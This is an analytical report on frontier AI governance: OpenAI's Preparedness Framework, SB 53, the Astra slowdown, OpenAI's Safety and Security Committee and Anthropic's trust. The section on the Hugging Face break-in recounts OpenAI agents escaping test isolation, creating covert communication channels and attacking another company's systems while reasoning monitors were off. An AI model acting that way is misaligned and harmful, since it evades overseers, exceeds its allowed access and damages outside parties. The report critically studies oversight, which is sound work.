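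| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before anyone outside the company uses it. At all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

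OpenAI had specified no such standard when it wrote this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, pointed out the gap. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. The halt is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI can end it by writing a standard that nobody outside the company has to approve.

The decision begins with automated tests. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or orders deeper study. The group then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which it should try to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting them. The board can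 reverse the leadership's decisions.

The group also depends on the staff who do the testing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. They would prevent a straight race to the bottom if OpenAI applied them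 honestly, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million, each of which must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and responds to catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

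The provision of SB 53 that matters most for a company's promises requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that broke a voluntary framework risked its reputation, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can also sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

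SB 53 leaves the content of a framework almost entirely to the developer. It sets no level of danger at which development must stop, and the state does not approve frameworks. A developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty after a developer violates the law, but SB 53 does not authorise anyone to halt a training run or a release.

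The $1 million penalty is also small, less than an hour of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which exceeded $10 billion. A court finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine, especially before a sale of shares. Much of the law's force may therefore still come from the threat to a company's reputation, though a public official with evidence can damage that reputation more than a private critic can.

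### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious allegation came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 because OpenAI had not put in place all the safeguards its own framework required.

The dispute was over the framework's entry for models with High cyber capability, which requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself doing harm, before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI replied that this applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI called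 the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger from models with High cyber capability, and safeguards against a model acting alone matter less if the model can't do so for long. But the list of required safeguards doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. Elsewhere, under possible responses to long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, though a court might well hesitate to penalise a company over a table that can be read two ways.

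In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". Whether or not the allegation is true, it exposed a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. The developer writes the rules, runs the tests that decide whether they apply, and can then argue that its own wording was unclear.

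### A second, narrower framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. The document serves the same purpose under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The Preparedness Framework remained in force alongside it as OpenAI's own policy.

| Provision | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
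|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No halt rule; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
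| Models in internal use | Safeguards during development at Critical level, and for large-scale internal use at High cyber level | Mainly models released outside the company; internal use "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use outside testers where it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards, then advises the chief executive | Makes recommendations; the document refers readers to the older framework for details |
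| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | No such clause |
| Changes | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Legal staff oversee changes; a board committee sees material ones; OpenAI publishes reasons within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain call the new document a watered-down version of the old one, and they have a strong case on the halt rule. The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the old Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI's drafters evidently worked from the original, but they left out the instruction to halt. The new text implies that OpenAI should continue developing a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it names no level at which work must stop.

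Other parts of the criticism are overstated. The older promise on outside testers already had many conditions. The new framework covers much smaller disasters and has no clause about rivals. It also restores manipulation as a covered risk, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it sets no tiers for manipulation and describes the company's approach as exploratory.

### Whether enforcement shrinks the promise

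Companies may promise less once a state can hold them to their promises. A penalty for breaking a promise gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep expensive promises out of the enforceable document, and a promise to halt development could be the most expensive. The timing also fits this explanation, since OpenAI designated the narrower framework less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex release. Anthropic had similarly separated its commitments in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

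OpenAI (2026) gave a different explanation, describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It described the new framework as an application of the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". According to the new framework, the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophe differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed the laws of California, New York and Illinois on OpenAI's behalf as progress towards a common baseline.

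This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the halt rule belongs only in the voluntary one, since SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from promising more than the minimum. Still, a lawyer asked to write a compliance document would probably leave the rule out even if the company had no plan to break it.

The evidence also doesn't show that enforcement is the main reason promises weaken. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, although it had already moved its legal obligations into another document. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken a promise that no state enforces. And when the law specifies what a framework must cover, as the European code does with manipulation, OpenAI has included it. The more defensible conclusion is that companies will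 put roughly what the law requires into an enforceable framework. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage risk, and they do. A legislature that wanted frameworks to include a rule for when to halt would have to require one.

### Astra reaches the threshold

The slowdown of summer 2026 began with an accident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later attributed this pause to the incident, so the framework's trigger did not cause the best-known pause of the summer.

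The trigger became relevant on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Astra was an unreleased model that had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

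By 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, along with OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Altman said that no single event had prompted the slowdown and that capabilities had grown faster than researchers expected, while executives gave no estimate of the delay (杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

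On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with clearance from the board's safety committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it was the first model the company had placed at that level.

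OpenAI slowed down before it had proof that Astra was Critical. This caution matters because a company under pressure could easily have asked for another month of tests. But OpenAI let work that met its new controls continue, although a plain reading of the framework would require it to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet made a final determination, or that it had specified the missing safeguards by listing new controls on 7 August. The first answer no longer held once OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The second mistakes a list of measures for a standard, because OpenAI listed isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights without specifying how well any of them had to work.

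OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time and only announced during the slowdown that it would. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the April 2025 version was still current and complained that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. Some improvisation was probably unavoidable, since nobody in early 2025 knew exactly what Astra would be able to do. But OpenAI could have set a minimum standard for restarting, which the board or an outsider could have used to check the decision of 28 August.

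The release is easier to justify, because the framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. These are substantial improvements, though OpenAI chose the tests and decided what result was sufficient.

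The abilities that set off the trigger were also commercially valuable. OpenAI was courting customers who wanted its models to defend them against cyberattacks, and it regarded those sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI slowed down despite this pressure, but its leadership kept control of how much to stop and when to resume.

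SB 53 would have been of limited use if OpenAI had ignored the halt rule. The framework that OpenAI designated under the law does not include the rule, and most of the disputed work happened before release, when that framework only partly applies. The attorney general might have argued that OpenAI's public statements about the rule were misleading, but that is harder to prove than a broken commitment. On 28 September, a month after restarting its largest run, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

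## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a nonprofit can overrule him. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The charity's board still controls the company, and one of its committees, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can halt a release. Directors who answer to a charity should feel less commercial pressure than executives who answer to investors, but the events of November 2023 showed that such pressure could still reach the board.

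### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had more freedom to do this than most boards. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI's rules barred the independent ones from holding shares. Investors could not vote on who the directors were, and the company's operating agreement advised them to view their investment as something like a donation. Four days later Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

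The staff applied the most direct pressure. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft made the threat credible. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computing power for its models, and within three days it had offered Altman a new research group to lead. According to the letter, Microsoft had also promised a job to any employee who followed him. If the board had stood by its decision, it would have governed a company with almost no staff, while the same people continued their work at Microsoft.

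Employees also had money at stake. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). No one knows how much the share sale influenced the letter, since many employees also admired Altman and the board gave them almost no explanation. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal.

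Altman has since called the episode a kind of governance failure. He told a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". When lawyers raised the remark at a trial in 2026, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. He was right on both counts, since the board kept its legal powers and the directors used them to undo their own decision.

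However, the dismissal did not test whether the board could halt work over safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also about the most provocative step a board can take, and staff might have accepted a month's delay to a model with little protest.

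The review's finding makes trust and safety sound more separate than they are, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports similar testimony from Mira Murati in 2026. She said that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

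### From giving advice to halting releases

The new board set up the SSC in May 2024, and it was weak at first. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders were also members. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024).

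The review produced a more independent committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee. The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", a phrase that might not cover updates to existing models, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

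OpenAI had created these powers for itself and could have withdrawn them. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring in which a new public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Critics thought the plan would give the nonprofit no more say over the company than any minority shareholder.

Because OpenAI was a charity, two state officials could object. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone alive. In late October 2025, after a review of more than a year, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions and the two attorneys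 general agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and received about 26% of its shares.

### What the agreements allow the committee to do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers. The Delaware conditions are very similar.

| Matter | What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
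|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release | It doesn't mention halting training |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | It doesn't define "safety and security" precisely, and the contract is not public |
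| Directors' duties | On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" | Profit still counts in other decisions |
| The chair | The chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not the company's, may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same regular information as its directors, plus anything they receive on AI safety | The chair has no vote at those meetings |
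| Resources | The company must supply staff, models and research that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge; if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides | It sets no minimum |
| Changes | The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority | The attorney general gets notice, not a veto |

The provision on risk thresholds lets the committee halt a release because it is worried, without having to show that the model has crossed a risk threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The committee can therefore avoid the kind of argument OpenAI had with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. But nothing in the agreement requires the committee to halt a release, so much depends on who its members are and what information they receive.

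The duty to consider only the mission is the most direct attempt yet to use the law to keep commercial pressure out of decisions about correcting AI systems. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation are allowed to accept a costly delay, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the cost to shareholders when deciding safety questions.

This duty would be hard to enforce because a director who wanted the revenue could always say that the model had seemed safe. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original restructuring, described the possible lawsuits on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Either attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking the agreement, and Delaware's could also sue the nonprofit's directors for failing in their duty to the public. Shareholders could try to sue the company for neglecting its mission, though he knew of no reported case in which shareholders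 had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission that way. All these suits would need evidence of why the directors acted as they did, so Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist on written records made at the time of each important safety decision.

The extent of the committee's authority over training is also uncertain. It oversees the company's practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that its approval right covers both. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, guessed that the committee could probably stop a training run. That may be right, but the strongest measure in the text is halting a release, and a company that wanted to resist would start by pointing to that limit.

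### Two formal requests for delay

Just after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used those powers, because its proceedings were confidential (Matt O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The public learned more because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, sued to undo the restructuring. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had delayed a model. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he also said that the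 company had not pushed back.

This is sworn evidence that the committee has used its authority, and most promises to pause have no such evidence behind them. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because a product team that expects awkward questions has a reason to prepare answers. But the testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and at what cost. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they were very reluctant to give. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, whereas the agreement allows the committee to require them. He described no case in which the committee overruled Altman on a release that the company was determined to make.

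When the SSC cleared GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026, OpenAI still had no written standard against which the committee could judge a Critical model's safeguards. The committee could have demanded one before approving the release. Perhaps it thought the test results were good enough, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the decision later that month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's choice. The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved, but the announcement is poor evidence either way.

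### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

The SSC's clearest power is over releases, but the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's worst known safety failure of 2026, involved models that OpenAI was still training and testing. The agents responsible had been taking part in tests of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain has compiled a chronology from OpenAI's statements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What OpenAI did |
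|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages; a team noticed this in May but didn't grasp its significance | Carried on |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the hacking tests | The responders advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Repaired the server, which also wiped the agents' messages |
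| 7 July | Staff had patched the fault behind the crash | Resumed the tests; the agents found another way to communicate |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend; OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its models were responsible | Identified its models only after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack on 16 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its models had done it | Disclosed the incident and said that the SSC would oversee the investigation |

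Around 700 agents took part in the attack and carried out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI has automated monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not been running them on these tests.

There is no public evidence that the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. Its only known role is the one OpenAI announced on 21 July. Kolter is entitled to whatever information the company's directors receive, but that helps little if the directors haven't heard either. On 27 June and 7 July, relatively junior people made what turned out to be correction decisions. They probably saw these as routine engineering, and so didn't recognise a danger they could escalate.

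A power to halt releases could not have fixed this, but a rule requiring staff to suspend a test and tell the committee whenever agents broke out of their isolation might have. Such a rule could have applied as early as May, and certainly by July. It would have produced some false alarms, and a committee that hears about every odd log entry will soon stop reading the reports. But one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so someone responsible for reviewing incidents across teams might have noticed a pattern that each team missed.

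It is less clear that commercial pressure was to blame, and the attack looks mostly like the result of misjudgement. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and lists OpenAI as potentially in breach of the duty to put the mission first. Its chronology supports the first claim better than the second. Restarting the tests three days after a crash might have been hasty, or the engineers might have sincerely thought they had fixed a bug. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems without permission, though those cases seem to have been less serious.

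OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, independently investigate the agents' behaviour. They published their investigation in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### Who does the committee's work

The SSC's members have other jobs. In November 2025 Whitmer said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode", and Wiblin thought that dozens of staff would not be excessive. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to give out grants and run its general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could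 hire staff. He and Whitmer are both members of Not For Private Gain, so their criticisms and the group's shouldn't count as separate findings.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. According to the Daily Journal, Altman replied that its wealth was mainly in shares it couldn't readily sell, and that it had only very recently had any money to give away. This explains the shortage of staff to give money away but not the shortage of staff to oversee safety, at least since October 2025, when the company agreed to lend the nonprofit staff for free.

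Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense to keep the research where the models are, but checking the company's safety decisions is a separate job, which belongs to a committee of the nonprofit under the agreements.

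OpenAI could reply that the committee can get help from the company's own safety staff. Kolter told the court that about 200 people there work on safety, according to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). They know the models better than any small office could, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and their pay depends partly on the company's value. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and is now its chief futurist, acknowledged in court that he held shares worth millions of dollars and had sold others for more than $10 million. Such holdings don't necessarily corrupt anyone's advice, but a committee that relies on company staff is relying on people who would lose money if it stopped a major release.

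Employees may also worry about their jobs. In October 2026 three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak up and unsure where the limits now lay. The three denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified. Even a justified dismissal could do damage if it discouraged other researchers from telling the committee things that management had not.

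According to the letter, Balesni had been talking to board members and senior executives about industry-wide limits on models that are hard to monitor, so at least one researcher could reach the directors. The letter also mentions a petition in favour of pacing AI development, signed by 394 OpenAI employees. Staff forced the board to retreat in 2023, but many might side with the SSC if it stopped a model in 2026.

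The three also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its plan to bring outside assessors into the company. OpenAI began the first such assessments in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### One set of directors on two boards

In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. When the nonprofit uses its power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, its board members are therefore mostly deciding on their own seats. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo, who was on the SSC, heads the company that runs Poe, a chatbot platform and major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI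 customers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The nonprofit's board also chooses who serves on the SSC. The agreements named Kolter as the first chair and require the chair to stay off the company's board, but they don't protect him or the other members from replacement. Shareholders can't remove anyone from the nonprofit's board or the SSC, though they can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

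One advantage of overlap is that directors who help run the company know its plans, while a wholly separate board might learn of a release when everyone else did. The committee's narrow power is also arguably worth more than the complete control the nonprofit used to have. A listener made this argument to Whitmer, saying that OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years and nobody believed in the nonprofit's control any more, but the attorneys general were now paying attention. Whitmer thought the argument reasonable, though he regards the restructuring as a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been. The events of 2023 support the argument, since the board's complete legal control lasted four days once it was used against Altman.

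The size of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is harder to defend as a safeguard. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the business, with a claim on any profits above a cap on investors' returns. Its stake was worth roughly $130 billion when the restructuring closed and is now worth close to $200 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed and might bias the SSC's decisions on releases.

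The directors' duty to consider only the mission is supposed to shield safety decisions from commercial pressure. It forbids them to weigh the financial interests of stockholders, but the nonprofit is itself a stockholder and spends its money on the mission. A conscientious director might therefore consider the share price for the mission's sake, because a long delay could cost medical research billions of dollars. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked what would keep the foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

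Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that Sam Altman's dismissal endangered in 2023. Its finance chief has told employees that it will be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights will survive the listing. The nonprofit keeps control of the company as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board could decide to give up. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study it, but stopping it would probably take a lawsuit.

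### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI answered some of these criticisms in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the training of models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation said he observes the company's board without a vote. His appointment gave the nonprofit a second director who is not on the company's board, which the agreements required by late October. It also gave the committee another member who could question the company's researchers on technical matters without relying on a briefing.

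Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of rapidly improving AI permanently escaping human control to an acceptable level. He believes this risk is meaningful and puts it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stresses that these estimates are subjective. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps a developer can take on its own.

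His appointment does less to solve the other problems. He published his statement six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect the committee's best-known decision. He has one vote, and three of the committee's four members in late 2025 also sat on the company's board. Unless other members have changed, those who sit on the company's board still outnumber those who don't. He is also another part-time member. He kept his post as an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he has had to withdraw from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. The government has therefore lost some of his help, which is hard to replace because few people have his expertise.

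Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to the SSC because little of what it does is public. Neither the 2024 document that defines its authority nor the contract that gives it a right of approval has been published, and Kolter's account of its two formal delays became public only because he was under oath. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general a public report on its mission at least once a year. By early September 2026, some weeks before the deadline, it had not issued the first. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to state when the committee had used its powers, how many people and how much money it had, and what OpenAI had told it before the attack on Hugging Face.

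## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) sit outside the company's board and have no financial stake in the company, which should free them from much of the commercial pressure. But they have no general power to stop a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, although most of its members have also sat on OpenAI's board. The LTBT's trustees instead elect most of Anthropic's directors, who supervise the executives running the company. Commercial pressure can influence both the directors and the executives. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 also gave its founders and employees new ways to resist the trustees.

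### A shareholder with no profit to make

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. Anthropic gave the trust a place in this chain by making it a shareholder. When the company closed a funding round in 2023, it created a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and gave all of it to the trust. The stock now has no financial value, and Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it had very little even in 2023.

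The LTBT is a purpose trust, a type of trust that Delaware law permits and that has a purpose in place of beneficiaries. Its purpose matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Because the LTBT has no beneficiaries to do this, the trust agreement authorises Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, to enforce the trust. If the trustees became too indulgent towards the company, the parties with an express right to take them to court would therefore be the company itself and its larger investors, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

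Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Because terms are short, a trustee regularly needs the support of her colleagues to stay on. This is meant to hold trustees accountable, but it could also discourage a lone dissenter.

The trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The company also has to warn the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

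The number of directors the trust could elect grew from one of five to two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

### Why the designers wanted it

Anthropic explained the trust in terms of externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, such as those who breathe a factory's smoke. It expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including threats to national security and to humanity as a whole, and thought that laws and social norms had not yet adapted. Company law gives directors an incentive to favour shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors in shares, which adds to that incentive.

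Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) solved part of this problem. In an interview for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could have weighed such doubts. But if they had accepted the offer anyway, no one except the shareholders could have held them to account. Anthropic wanted the trust to fill that gap as "a different kind of stockholder".

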